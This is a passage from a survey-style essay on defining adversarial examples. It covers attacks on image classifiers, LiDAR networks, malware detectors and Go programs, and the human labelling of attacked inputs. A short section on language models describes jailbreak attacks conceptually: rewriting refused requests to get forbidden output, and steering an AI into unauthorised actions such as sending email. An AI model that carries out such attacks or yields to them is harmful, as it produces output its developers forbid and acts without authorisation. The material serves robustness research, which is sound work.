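*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, published in July 2026, gives an example from undefended networks that label each point in a laser scan as road, car, building and so on. Its attack generated new scans from noise, using the label map from a real scene to set what each one should contain. At its strongest setting, the attack cut the accuracy score of CENet, the network whose gradients it used, by 64.2%. SegPGD, a version of PGD for this task, cut it by 91.6% with an ε of only 0.016.

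The generating attack was supposed to do somewhat less damage but produce more realistic scans. However, SegPGD's scans were closer to real ones on the researchers' own distance measure, scoring 107.8 against 136.1 for the generated scans. SegPGD also did slightly more damage to a second network, at 60.0% against 58.4%. The generating attack transferred better only in a comparison of weaker settings, where it did 40.1% damage to the second network and SegPGD did 21.7%.

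These results don't show that CENet is fairly robust to new scans. An attacker free to submit any scan could have submitted the scans SegPGD produced. CENet was also nearly useless on generated scans before the attack, scoring 9.19 out of 100, so the 64.2% cut lowered its score to about 3.3.

Gilmer and colleagues give two other signs of hardness inversion. One is a defence that looks more robust when the attacker knows the model's parameters than when the attacker doesn't. The other is a defence that does better against an attacker who will accept any error than against one who needs a particular error.

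Collins and colleagues found an inversion of the latter kind. When they used the large model ViT-H as the guide, pictures aimed at a random wrong class fooled the nine models 73.2% of the time on average, compared with 69.7% for pictures aimed at the most similar class, their substitute for accepting any error. They explain that the random targets were so hard to reach that the generator produced damaged pictures, which inflated the success rate. The more restricted attack probably scored higher here because pictures that weren't valid inputs were counted as successes, so an inversion doesn't always mean that the freer attack was too weak.

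A test can also be too weak without showing any inversion. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) reports that one defence had a robust accuracy of 32.32% under the PGD attack that its developers used, 8.16% under an improved version and 0.71% under a third attack. All three attacks were run on the same model and searched near known images. If a search can miss that many errors near known images, then finding no errors in a search of everything a generator can produce is very weak evidence of safety.

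### New questions for current models

Most of the evidence so far concerns image classifiers that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The leading language models can also read images and are far more capable, so they might no longer make errors on simple new inputs. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in November with *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that need no special knowledge. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them.

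The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. Kelly and colleagues put each question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average score fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

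Kelly and colleagues' exam resembles a transfer attack, in which an attacker collects inputs that fool an old model and tries them on a new one. They kept a question only if at least one model in a panel of earlier models had answered it incorrectly at least once, and 16 of the 18 tested models came out after the questions were finished. They did not need to compute gradients or perturb images to find these errors.

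A model's success on one question in a family of four did not reliably predict its success on the others. Each of the 12 best models made errors in some families, and in 61% to 85% of those families it failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. Different models often failed on the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models made errors on the same question. That question received 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, compared with 11 for the other three combined. Errors that many models share are especially useful to an attacker who can't inspect the target model.

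These results don't show that people are more reliable than models. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' scores, although people saw only the originals and had one try at each. People and models found different questions hard. For 86 of the 136 originals, all four people who tried the question got it right, and at least one model failed at least once on 60 of those 86. Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, while people did best on the questions about images.

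The exam also doesn't test whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to new inputs, since Kelly and colleagues didn't measure that robustness or compare models trained with and without it. It shows only that a model can have very high accuracy and still make errors on valid, unperturbed inputs, and that someone can find those errors by hand.

In 8% of the wrong answers on the exam, the model accepted a false premise or overlooked a changed detail in a well-known puzzle, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle with an altered key condition. The robust digit classifiers in the MNIST experiments made a similar mistake when they kept the old label for a digit that had become a different one.

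## Who decides the true label

Those digit classifiers were judged wrong only because people agreed that the digits had changed. If the altered digits had kept their original labels, the classifiers' answers would have been marked correct. An attack without a starting input has no original label to copy, so people have to label every picture, which is the main practical drawback of such attacks.

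Having people confirm labels would take a lot of work. Bunzel's CIFAR-10 results under the l∞ limit cover 98 models with a mean robust accuracy of 53.4%. If each model was attacked on all 10,000 test images, the attacks caused about 457,000 errors, all of which a computer could score. Having three people confirm each label would take about 1.4 million judgements, and more for every new model. People also disagree with each other and with the label the generator was meant to produce. Song and colleagues' labellers confirmed only about half of the images generated as 1s.

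Labels copied from a nearby test image cover very few of the images an attacker could submit. Brown and colleagues estimated what share of all possible 229-by-229 images lie within 16 brightness levels of an ImageNet test image. Their formula gives a fraction with more than 47,000 zeros after the decimal point (they report about 4,500, apparently by mistake). Nearly all the other images are static, but they also include every photograph not yet taken.

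### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which a model has to tell birds from bicycles and attackers may submit any picture of either. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, suggested photographs, 3D renderings, composites and the output of generative models. The team wanted human labels dependable enough to decide who wins prize money, and chose this task because people can label almost any image as a bird, a bicycle or neither. Ordinary models already get perfect scores on normal test images, but a hand-written program probably couldn't tell the two apart.

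At least three people judge each submitted picture. They rate whether it contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle, each on a four-step scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". A judge who chooses either end of the scale must also be confident that no other judge will guess the opposite. The picture counts only if every judge is certain that it contains one of the two and not the other. The object must also be real, fill at least half the picture, and be neither cut off nor partly hidden.

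The model can answer "bird" or "bicycle", or it can abstain. If it gives the wrong class for one accepted picture, the attacker has broken it. Abstaining on an attacker's picture costs the model nothing, so the rules need something to stop a model from abstaining on everything. For this they use a private set of ordinary pictures and a threshold of 80%, but Brown and colleagues word the rule in three ways:

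- The model must reach 80% accuracy on the set.
- The model may abstain on at most 20% of the set.
- The model must have perfect accuracy on 80% of the set.

Suppose a model labels 850 of the set's 1,000 pictures correctly and the other 150 incorrectly, without abstaining. It passes under the first two wordings but probably fails under the third. The third is closest to how the organisers scored the warm-up round, when they reported each model's accuracy on the 80% of pictures it answered.

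Attackers get the model's code and parameters, and the organisers publish all attacks at the end of each week. Half the prize money goes to the first defence that survives for 90 days after the organisers put a prize on breaking it. Defenders can appeal against a label, and a review board can ask more people or decide the label itself. Before paying the main prize, the board must also re-examine every picture the judges rejected, since a defence might have survived only because the judges rejected a valid attack.

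Requiring unanimity makes a recorded error very hard to dispute, but it also excludes many pictures that matter. A picture of a bicycle half hidden behind a parked car is ineligible, although a self-driving car has to recognise the bicycle. Brown and Olsson required unanimity to make the contest as easy as possible for defenders. A winning model would have shown that it could handle pictures that are easy to label.

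No model got the chance. The contest was to begin only after somebody beat three fixed attacks in the warm-up. These attacks altered existing pictures with small l∞ changes, small l2 changes, or rotations and shifts. An ordinary network scored 1.6%, 4.0% and 92.2% against them, according to Brown and colleagues' project page. On 14 December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defence that scored 100% on all three.

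In April 2020, the organisers were checking this entry and "preparing to launch" the full contest, according to a status note in a copy of the project page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. A listing of the project updated in December 2025 gives 17 September 2020 as the date of the last change to its files. The prize phase appears never to have taken place.

The contest therefore produced no results for images made from scratch. The perfect warm-up score is also weak evidence of robustness, as the organisers had expected. They showed that adding random noise to the input and hiding the model's confidence were enough to stop both small-perturbation attacks.

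### When a small change alters the label

Starting from a labelled picture removes the need for judges only if the change preserves the true label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds of adversarial example, one in which the true label stays the same and one in which it changes. Both start from an image x that the model classifies correctly and change it to an x′ within ε of x.

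- In a sensitivity-based example, f(x′) ≠ f(x). The model's answer changes, and the tester assumes that the true label doesn't.
- In an invariance-based example, f(x′) = f(x) but o(x′) ≠ o(x), and x′ still has a true label. The picture now shows something else, and the model's answer stays the same.

Robust error uses the label of x, so it counts the model's prediction on every invariance-based example as correct, and it would count a prediction that matched the new true label as an error.

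*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier paper by the same five researchers, describes a simple model with this fault. The model rounds every pixel of a digit to black or white before classifying it. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so changes of less than 0.5 rarely affect the rounded image, which makes the model very robust. But if an attacker turns a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes with a brightness of 0.45, people see a 4, while the model still classifies the image as a 1 because rounding deletes the strokes.

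To make such examples automatically, the researchers didn't need to consult a model at all:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8.
2. Search the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. This might be a 3.
3. Change the 8 towards the 3. Under an l∞ limit, each pixel moves by up to ε. Under the l0 norm, which counts changed pixels, the program changes only the groups of pixels that seem to matter.

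One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the l∞ limit. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. All forty agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

| Change to the digit | Made by | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| l0, about 26 of 784 pixels in successful cases | Program | 55% |
| l∞, ε = 0.3 | Program | 21% |
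| l∞, ε = 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| l∞, ε = 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| l∞, ε = 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The 55% is probably slightly too high. Tramèr and colleagues say that at least 70% of the judges had to agree on the new label, but their totals for changed, unchanged and undecided digits add up to 107 out of 100. The earlier paper gives 48 changed digits under the 70% rule, and replacing 55 with 48 brings the total to 100. It also gives 14 where the table has 21. The higher figures probably include digits for which the new label got the most votes but less than 70%.

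Even 14% is surprising at ε = 0.3, because Goodfellow's comparison of MNIST digits had made that limit look safe. The comparison covered only digits in the dataset, and an altered 3 can look like a 5 to people without being within 0.3 of any 5 in it.

On the 37 digits that people relabelled at ε = 0.4, an undefended network's predictions matched the new labels 51% of the time, compared with 8% for Binary-ABS, a defence with 60% robust accuracy at that distance by the usual measure. At ε = 0.3, the undefended network matched the new labels on seven of the 21 relabelled digits (33%), while Binary-ABS and the network that Mądry and colleagues trained for that limit matched none. However, this sample is small, and the undefended network in the earlier paper also matched none.

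A better controlled comparison used networks adversarially trained at different values of ε, from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger ε agreed with people less often about the altered digits. Even a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training helped, but at large values of ε the adversarially trained networks still did worse than the undefended one.

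The same problem affects certificates. One defence came with a proof that its accuracy on MNIST was at least 87% under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits that the program altered within this limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, as the proof would lead one to expect. It agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof is correct, but for many of these digits the original label was no longer right. (These digits were an attacker's choice, so 63% isn't an estimate of the model's accuracy on altered digits in general.)

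Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that solves this problem is as hard as the classification task itself. Suppose a measure always put two pictures with the same label closer together than two pictures with different labels. Then one labelled picture per class would be enough to classify every new picture correctly, by giving it the label of the nearest example.

### How often the copied label is wrong

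A limit of 0.4 is very large, and the researchers set out to change the labels. Ordinary tests on colour photographs use an ε of 8/255 and attacks that only try to change the model's answer. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) built the CIFAR-10 model with the 73.71% robust accuracy, for which AutoAttack found an error on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they also checked how often people can still recognise the attacked images.

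Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of these 2,629 images. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 28% of the model's recorded errors and 7% of the test set.

For about 284 of the 727 invalid images (39%), the model and most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer. The attack had, for example, turned a cat into a recognisable dog. If the true label is the one people would give, the benchmark wrongly counted these answers as errors. The other invalid images no longer showed any class clearly. Leaving out all 727 raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

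The study used only three judges, all from the model's own team, so they had a stake in the result. Their rule for validity is also only one of several reasonable ones. They looked only at images that the model had supposedly got wrong. If an attack changed the true label of any of the other 7,371 images while the model kept its old answer, the judges would have missed the error. AutoAttack doesn't search for such cases, so there may not be many, but counting them would lower the model's score.

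Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would correctly label 90.46% of all the altered images, assuming no mistakes on those 7,371. The paper also projects that robustness will level off near the same figure as computing power grows. Both results suggest that no model can score close to 100% on this benchmark as long as the benchmark uses copied labels.

The copied labels probably become less reliable as models improve. An attack on a weak model can succeed with noise that means nothing to people. A robust model ignores most of that noise, so the attack has to change something people would also notice. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) gives an example from the bird-or-bicycle pictures. Attacks on the paper's robust model gave bicycles obvious features of birds, and gave birds features of bicycles. The contest's judges might well have rejected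 such pictures as ambiguous.

There is less evidence from other datasets. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks on a CIFAR-100 model "not infrequently" changed what people saw, even within 8/255, but gives no percentage. In an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues (2018), which Bartoldson and colleagues discuss, small perturbations made people less accurate when the images appeared only briefly, but generally not when people had time to look. That experiment used attacks on ordinary networks, which may explain why its results differ.

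A benign starting input greatly reduces the need for judges but doesn't remove it. On CIFAR-10, the label copied from that input seems to be wrong for about 7% of images at the usual perturbation limit, and a tester can correct for this by checking a sample.

### Does the picture look altered?

Many studies with human judges ask a different question: whether a picture looks as if someone has modified it. The largest in this field is SCOOTER, by Fazlija and colleagues, which tested six attacks that alter photographs without a norm bound. Their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example has three conditions:

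1. People's most common label for x′ is the same as for the original x.
2. The model's answer for x′ differs from that label, although the model classified x correctly.
3. On a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), the average rating of altered images is within a small tolerance of the average for real ones. The study used a tolerance of 0.2.

The definition leaves out images made from scratch. Fazlija and colleagues explain that such an image isn't a modification of anything and has no original for the model to have classified correctly. The third condition would still work, because it compares altered images with real ones in general. Participants never saw an image beside its original, so researchers could collect the same ratings for generated images.

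Each of the 346 participants passed tests of colour vision and comprehension, then rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones. Fazlija and colleagues required positive evidence that the average ratings for the two groups were within 0.2 of each other, because finding no difference with the usual statistical test might only mean that the study was too small. They also had GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, rate the same kinds of images.

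| Attack | Alters the photo with | Success against a robust ResNet-50 | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Altered images GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Colour | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90.2% |
| NCF | Colour | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | Diffusion model | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29.5% |
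| ACA | Diffusion model | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61.4% |

People noticed traces of all six attacks. AdvPP had the smallest gap between real and altered images, at 1.11 points, more than five times the tolerance. NCF fooled the model most often and was the easiest to spot. The robust target may have made the attacks more visible than usual, because weaker changes wouldn't have fooled it.

As a first screen, GPT-4o cost about $4.90 for a full set of almost 3,000 images, while a study with people cost about £215. It accepted 95.8% of the real photographs and caught roughly nine in ten altered images from four of the attacks. But it missed most of AdvPP's images, which were also the hardest for people, so a researcher with a subtle attack would still need human judges. A current model might do better.

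The participants in SCOOTER never said what the images showed, so their ratings don't test the first condition of the definition. This matters most for ACA. Fazlija and colleagues describe its output as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, which makes it risky to assume that the labels carried over.

Whether an input looks altered and whether its true label has changed are separate questions, and they can have opposite answers. A stop sign covered in stickers looks altered but is still a stop sign. Some of the CIFAR-10 images that deceived Bartoldson and colleagues' judges might pass as untouched photographs of the wrong animal. Which question matters depends on the attacker. Someone wearing a disguise to get past guards has to look normal, but a troll's picture only has to show something objectionable.

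Whether people notice that an image has been altered is a separate question from whether they can still name the object in it, and results on one don't answer the other. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), on attacks against models that read both images and text, reports that people looking for changes flagged 42% of altered images at an ε of 16 and 27.4% at an ε of 8. The participants may have missed the rest or hesitated to call an image altered, since their accuracy on clean images also fell at an ε of 8. Either way, the percentages don't measure whether people could still name the object.

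In the *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), staff scored each altered image on whether it kept the original's meaning and on its visual quality. Although the attacks were called "unrestricted", entrants had to start from the organisers' images.

### Pictures of nothing

Judges can also find nothing in an image to label. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies images and keeps the most successful ones, to make pictures that people can't recognise but that a network classifies with high confidence. Researchers call these fooling images. A network that labels a meaningless pattern a bicycle with near certainty is clearly wrong, but whether the image is an adversarial example depends on the definition used.

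Song and colleagues' sets P and U contain only valid inputs, so they exclude fooling images. The bird-or-bicycle contest also excludes them, since its judges discard random noise, but Tramèr and colleagues give such inputs a "garbage" label. Their broad definition of an adversarial example covers any input created to make the model's answer differ from the true label. Under that definition, a classifier that cannot answer "garbage" is wrong about every meaningless input, so an attacker can succeed with television static. To avoid this, either the model must be able to abstain or the definition must exclude garbage. Tramèr and colleagues exclude it from their invariance-based examples.

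A search that begins with random pixels produces what Fenaux and Kerschbaum call ungrounded images, which count as adversarial examples under the broad definition if a confident answer to nonsense is an "incorrect answer". An attacker can also start from a photograph and reach an unrecognisable image. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by searching for a change that is at least a certain size but keeps the model's answer the same. On CIFAR-10, the photographs become coloured noise, yet the model still gives the original label with almost complete confidence.

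Borji tested recognisability mainly with a second network, which had no part in the attack. On the most heavily changed images, the second network scored 48.5%, while the attacked model still scored 100%. A pilot with five people also found a gap, but the sample was too small to measure it well. On images with the same amount of random noise, the second network scored only about 15%, so the attack preserves some of the picture. Adversarial training did nothing to prevent the effect.

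Borji calls the model's answers correct, which they are if the label comes from the original photograph. If the label comes from people looking at the final image, many of these images have no true label and the model should have abstained. Knowing the starting input and being certain of its label is therefore not enough to determine whether the model made an error.

The list of possible answers often determines whether a meaningless input has a true label. A phone that recognises its owner's face classifies each input as "owner" or "not the owner", and static is plainly not the owner. If static unlocks the phone, the phone has made an ordinary error on a valid input. But the same static has no true label for a classifier that can only answer "bird" or "bicycle". A developer can remove much of the uncertainty about meaningless inputs by adding "none of these" to the possible answers, as long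 as the judges can choose it too.

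## Inputs that are hard to place on either side

People can agree on an input's true label and still disagree about whether it is an adversarial example, because both definitions depend on how somebody made it. Definition 1 requires that somebody crafted the input to cause an error, and Definition 2 requires that somebody created it from a benign sample. An image made by running PGD on a test photograph clearly meets both conditions, but inputs from several other well-known attacks are harder to classify.

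### Starts that the attacker generates

Song and colleagues' search starts with a picture that a generator makes from a random latent code. Suppose the picture is a clean 3 that the classifier labels correctly, and the search alters the picture until the classifier labels it an 8. This is much like a grounded attack, except that the starting picture didn't exist until the attacker generated it.

If the attacker had downloaded the same image of a 3 from a stranger's post, the attack would plainly be grounded, even though the pixels would be identical. There is still a practical reason to count Song and colleagues' attack as ungrounded. The attacker can discard an unhelpful starting image and generate another, and the image's only label is the class the attacker requested from the generator.

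Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, replace the two-way division with three kinds of adversarial example:

- A perturbation-based example lies within ε of a training or test image, under the same conditions as Song and colleagues' set P.
- An "unrestricted" example is a generated picture whose code lies within ε of another code. The classifier must be right about the picture from that other code, and the two pictures must have the same true label.
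- A "non-constrained" example is any picture that the classifier gets wrong and that comes from a generator trained to produce such pictures.

The definition of "unrestricted" used here describes Song and colleagues' attack, but it is much narrower than their set U, which is defined without codes or generators. This narrower definition is P with a generated picture in place of the test image, so under it the attack does have a starting picture.

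Non-constrained examples are supposed to be the ones "generated entirely from scratch", but their starting pictures reappear in the training:

1. The attacker trains an ordinary generator on real images.
2. The attacker copies it and trains the copy to produce pictures that the target classifier mislabels. A penalty keeps each picture close, in l2, to the one that the ordinary generator makes from the same code and class.

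Once the copy is trained, the attacker can feed it any code and get an adversarial image without a search. This step uses no starting image, but each output closely resembles an image that the ordinary generator would have made. The method assumes that every adversarial example has a benign image within ε. The paper acknowledges that if the penalty's weight is very large, the training objective resembles that of a perturbation attack.

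*AT-GAN* also presents the three kinds as nested sets, each containing the one before, but this doesn't follow from the definitions. There may be no generator in the scheme that can produce a given photograph with faint noise, and a generator trained to fool a classifier needn't reproduce everything an ordinary one can. The scheme is more useful as a list of three methods. The trained generator beat every other attack compared against adversarially trained models on MNIST, including Song and colleagues' search.

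### Patches and selected photographs

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that an attacker designs once to work in many scenes, including ones the attacker has never seen. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) calls such patches "image-independent". PGD, by contrast, fits its perturbation to one image. An attacker might print the patch and leave it on a table, so that a classifier mislabels any photograph of the table.

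When a photograph shows a scene containing an adversarial patch, the starting input is the scene without the patch, even if nobody photographed it that way. That scene is benign, and the photographer chose it. Under Definition 2, the photograph is grounded if an unphotographed scene can serve as the benign sample, as it did for the stop sign with stickers. Under Definition 1, the attacker crafted the patch but not the photograph, which a tourist may have taken without noticing the patch. The definition covers the photograph only if crafting part of an input is enough. The true label can also be uncertain when the patch fills most of the picture, since people may reasonably say that the picture shows the patch.

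Selected photographs raise the opposite problem, since nobody has altered them. ImageNet-A, for example, is a collection of natural photographs that its compilers chose because a classifier got them wrong. The starting input and the final input are the same benign image. Definition 2 doesn't apply because nobody created anything from the photograph. Definition 1 applies only if choosing an image counts as crafting it, which is also unclear for the test set attack. Song and colleagues' set U includes these photographs, but P can't, because the model would have to classify the same image both correctly and incorrectly.

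Entrants in the 2021 *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* could have submitted images from the web that were already known to fool classifiers, instead of modifying the supplied photographs. The organisers considered this effective but "meaningless in this competition". To discourage it, they multiplied the automatic score by a term based on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. The term is 1 at a distance of 0.2 or less and falls to 0 at 0.7, so an entry of unrelated photographs could score zero even if every one of them fooled the models.

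### How "unrestricted" came to mean edited

The organisers described an unrestricted attack as one that makes "large and visible modifications on the image". They supplied 15 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and kept only those that the target models classified correctly. The starting inputs were therefore existing, benign photographs, and the entrants could not choose them.

The winning team looked for the smallest l∞ change that would work. It raised the limit from 4 to at most 64 on the 0-to-255 scale, stopping once a separate group of models gave the true class a probability below 1%. This is a norm-bounded, grounded attack, like PGD, but the team kept the contest's term "unrestricted" in the title of its paper, *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022).

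The scoring explains much of this result, since the judges favoured small changes when marking visual quality. The winner averaged 2.85 out of 5 for quality, against 2.3 for the runner-up. The runner-up finished second despite fooling the models with only 46% of its images in the first stage, the lowest rate among the top five.

In 2018, Song and colleagues used "unrestricted" mainly for images they generated. By 2023, MaungMaung and colleagues were using it for both generated images and spatial changes to existing ones, much as Brown and colleagues had. Fazlija and colleagues' 2025 definition excluded images made from scratch. Convenience probably explains much of this change, since supplied photographs come with labels and judges can compare each altered image with its original.

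### When the starting file is malicious

In malware research, "benign" usually means harmless, but an attacker trying to get malware past a detector starts with a harmful file. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues studied this kind of attack with Android apps in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019). Their main target was DREBIN, a detector that adds up a weight for each feature it finds in an app. The attack copies code from harmless apps into a malicious one until the harmless features outweigh the suspicious ones. The added code never runs, so the malware works as before.

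Pierazzi and colleagues call this a problem-space attack because it has to produce a working app, whereas a feature-space attack only changes the list of numbers that the detector computes from the app. A designer of such an attack has to specify four things:

- which changes the attacker can make;
- what the file must still do afterwards;
- how it will look to a person who inspects it;
- which automatic clean-up steps it must survive.

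The malicious app the attacker chose counts as benign under Definition 2 because nobody had altered it, so modifying it produces a grounded adversarial example. If "benign" meant harmless, Definition 2 would exclude this attack even though it modifies an existing file.

The attack also uses a second kind of unaltered input, the harmless apps that supply the code. Definition 2 refers to only one benign sample and its label. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead insert malicious code into a harmless app. They lacked data with the malicious lines marked, so they didn't do this. Either method produces a file with harmless code and a working malicious function. But a tester who copied the label from the harmless app would count the detector's answer of "harmless" as correct. The label should depend on whether the malicious function survives, whichever file the attacker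 started from.

Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, DREBIN caught 5,330 before any attack, and a hardened version caught 4,108. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked only the apps that each detector had caught. Except for the apps that crashed the code-editing tool, every altered app evaded detection, usually after less than 100 seconds of editing. The attacker had to change more features to evade the hardened detector, but this made little difference to the finished apps, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

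Leaving out the apps that a detector already misses is reasonable if the attacker has to disguise one particular program. But Gilmer and colleagues describe a malware author who can submit anything that performs the intended function. This attacker would start with the apps that already get through, which were 10% of the total for DREBIN and 31% for the hardened version, so the hardening made the detector worse against this attacker. Researchers still develop problem-space attacks on Android detectors, as in *DroidBreaker* (2026).

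### Losing at Go

A Go program receives a board position and chooses a move, so an attacker can look for positions in which it chooses badly. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, started from positions in recorded games and added one or two stones that shouldn't affect the result, such as a stone deep inside territory that one player already controls. An attack counted only if the program played correctly in the original position and made an obvious mistake in the new one.

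To check that the added stones made no difference, the researchers required a strong program's estimate of the chance of winning to stay nearly the same when it searched 800 continuations per move. Because this program could also be fooled, they gave it the best move from the original position as a hint, much as a tester copies the label of an original photograph to the altered one. With two added stones, KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, played a losing move in 58% of one set of games when it searched 50 continuations. Amateur players confirmed that 90% of the examples they checked led to an obviously inferior move.

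This is a grounded attack limited to two stones, but no opponent could carry it out in a normal game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, object that an attacker who could force moves on KataGo could simply make it resign. Their own attacker starts from an empty board and plays only legal moves. They trained it in games against a fixed copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

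An adversarial Go program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. It won by luring KataGo into losing a large ring of stones. Amateurs can easily beat the adversarial program.

Lan and colleagues replied that this type of attacker won only because of an unusual scoring rule and would lose under realistic judging. The criticism was fair for an earlier version, which got KataGo to pass too soon. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the next attacker they trained found the ring trick.

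Read literally, Definition 2 might count every position in a game of Go as grounded, because the game starts from the empty board, an existing, unaltered input set by the rules. This reading isn't useful, because the empty board provides no label for a position a hundred moves later, and KataGo has placed about half of the stones by then.

The broad definition has the opposite problem because it covers ordinary strong play, which also includes moves designed to cause an opponent's mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues say they would hesitate to call a stronger program an attack. They look instead for a circle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs and amateurs beat the attacker. This pattern suggests that the attacker is exploiting a particular weakness. Neither definition requires such a circle.

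Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developers had added positions from the known attack to its training. The researchers alternated attack and defence training for nine rounds, and also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

| Defence | How the new attacker won | Positions searched per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
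|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, December 2023 version | A new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Known attack positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known attack positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
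| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defended program searched 4,096 positions. After each round of training, the program also usually beat the attackers it had already met, but it remained vulnerable to variations that people find no harder to handle than the original. Tseng and colleagues judge robustness by three measures, none of which requires a starting position: whether a program avoids game-losing blunders that a human wouldn't make, how much computing power a successful attacker needs, and whether extra search fixes the problem.

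Later work varies both the starting situation and the test for an error. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that searches for game settings in which a program plays badly, so the attacker chooses the starting situation. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), an adversary makes legal moves that steer a model towards an illegal reply. The rules determine whether the reply is an error, so the tester doesn't need a stronger program or a panel of amateurs to judge it.

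### Language models

Researchers haven't agreed on any limit to what an attacker may submit to a language model. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains this by comparing language models with image classifiers. A classifier's correct answer depends on what the picture shows, so an attack has to preserve that, and a norm bound is a rough way to ensure it does.

If a developer never wants a model to give instructions for building explosives, the rule is the same for every input. The attacker therefore doesn't have to preserve anything in the input, and there is no natural limit on how much they can change it.

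An attacker may rewrite a request that the model has refused or write a new one. Under Definition 2, the new request is ungrounded and the rewritten one is grounded. The starting input for the rewritten one is the refused request, which the attacker chose and which is benign only in the sense that it is unaltered. The difference hardly matters to the developer, who wants to prevent the same output in both cases.

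The broad definition covers both requests, but it also covers some trivial ones. A user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gets a forbidden output without revealing any new weakness. Rando and colleagues conclude that there is no clear standard for which inputs count as valid attacks.

It can also be hard to tell whether an attack has succeeded. Testers often use another language model to judge the output, and many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. This problem is separate from the lack of a limit on inputs. If an attacker tries to make an AI system take an unauthorised action, such as sending an email, a tester can easily check whether the email was sent, but the range of possible inputs is just as large.

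Some researchers think that preventing a harmful output in every context should be easier than classifying images, because the model doesn't have to work out when the output would be appropriate. Rando and colleagues answer that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard even to define what the model must never produce.

Researchers could still agree on an artificial limit, such as a maximum length for added text. Rando and colleagues favour well-defined problems of this kind for scientific work. Such a limit would make results comparable, as ε does for images. But ε also helps keep the label copied from the original image correct, and a limit on text would not serve that purpose when the same output is forbidden for every input.

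### Three questions instead of one bit

The bit in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's game records only whether the attacker receives a starting input. The cases above also differ in who chose the starting input and what the final input has to preserve.

| Case | Starting input | Who chose it | What the final input must preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search near a random code | A generated picture | The attacker, by random draw | The requested class |
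| AT-GAN | None during the attack | Nobody | The requested class |
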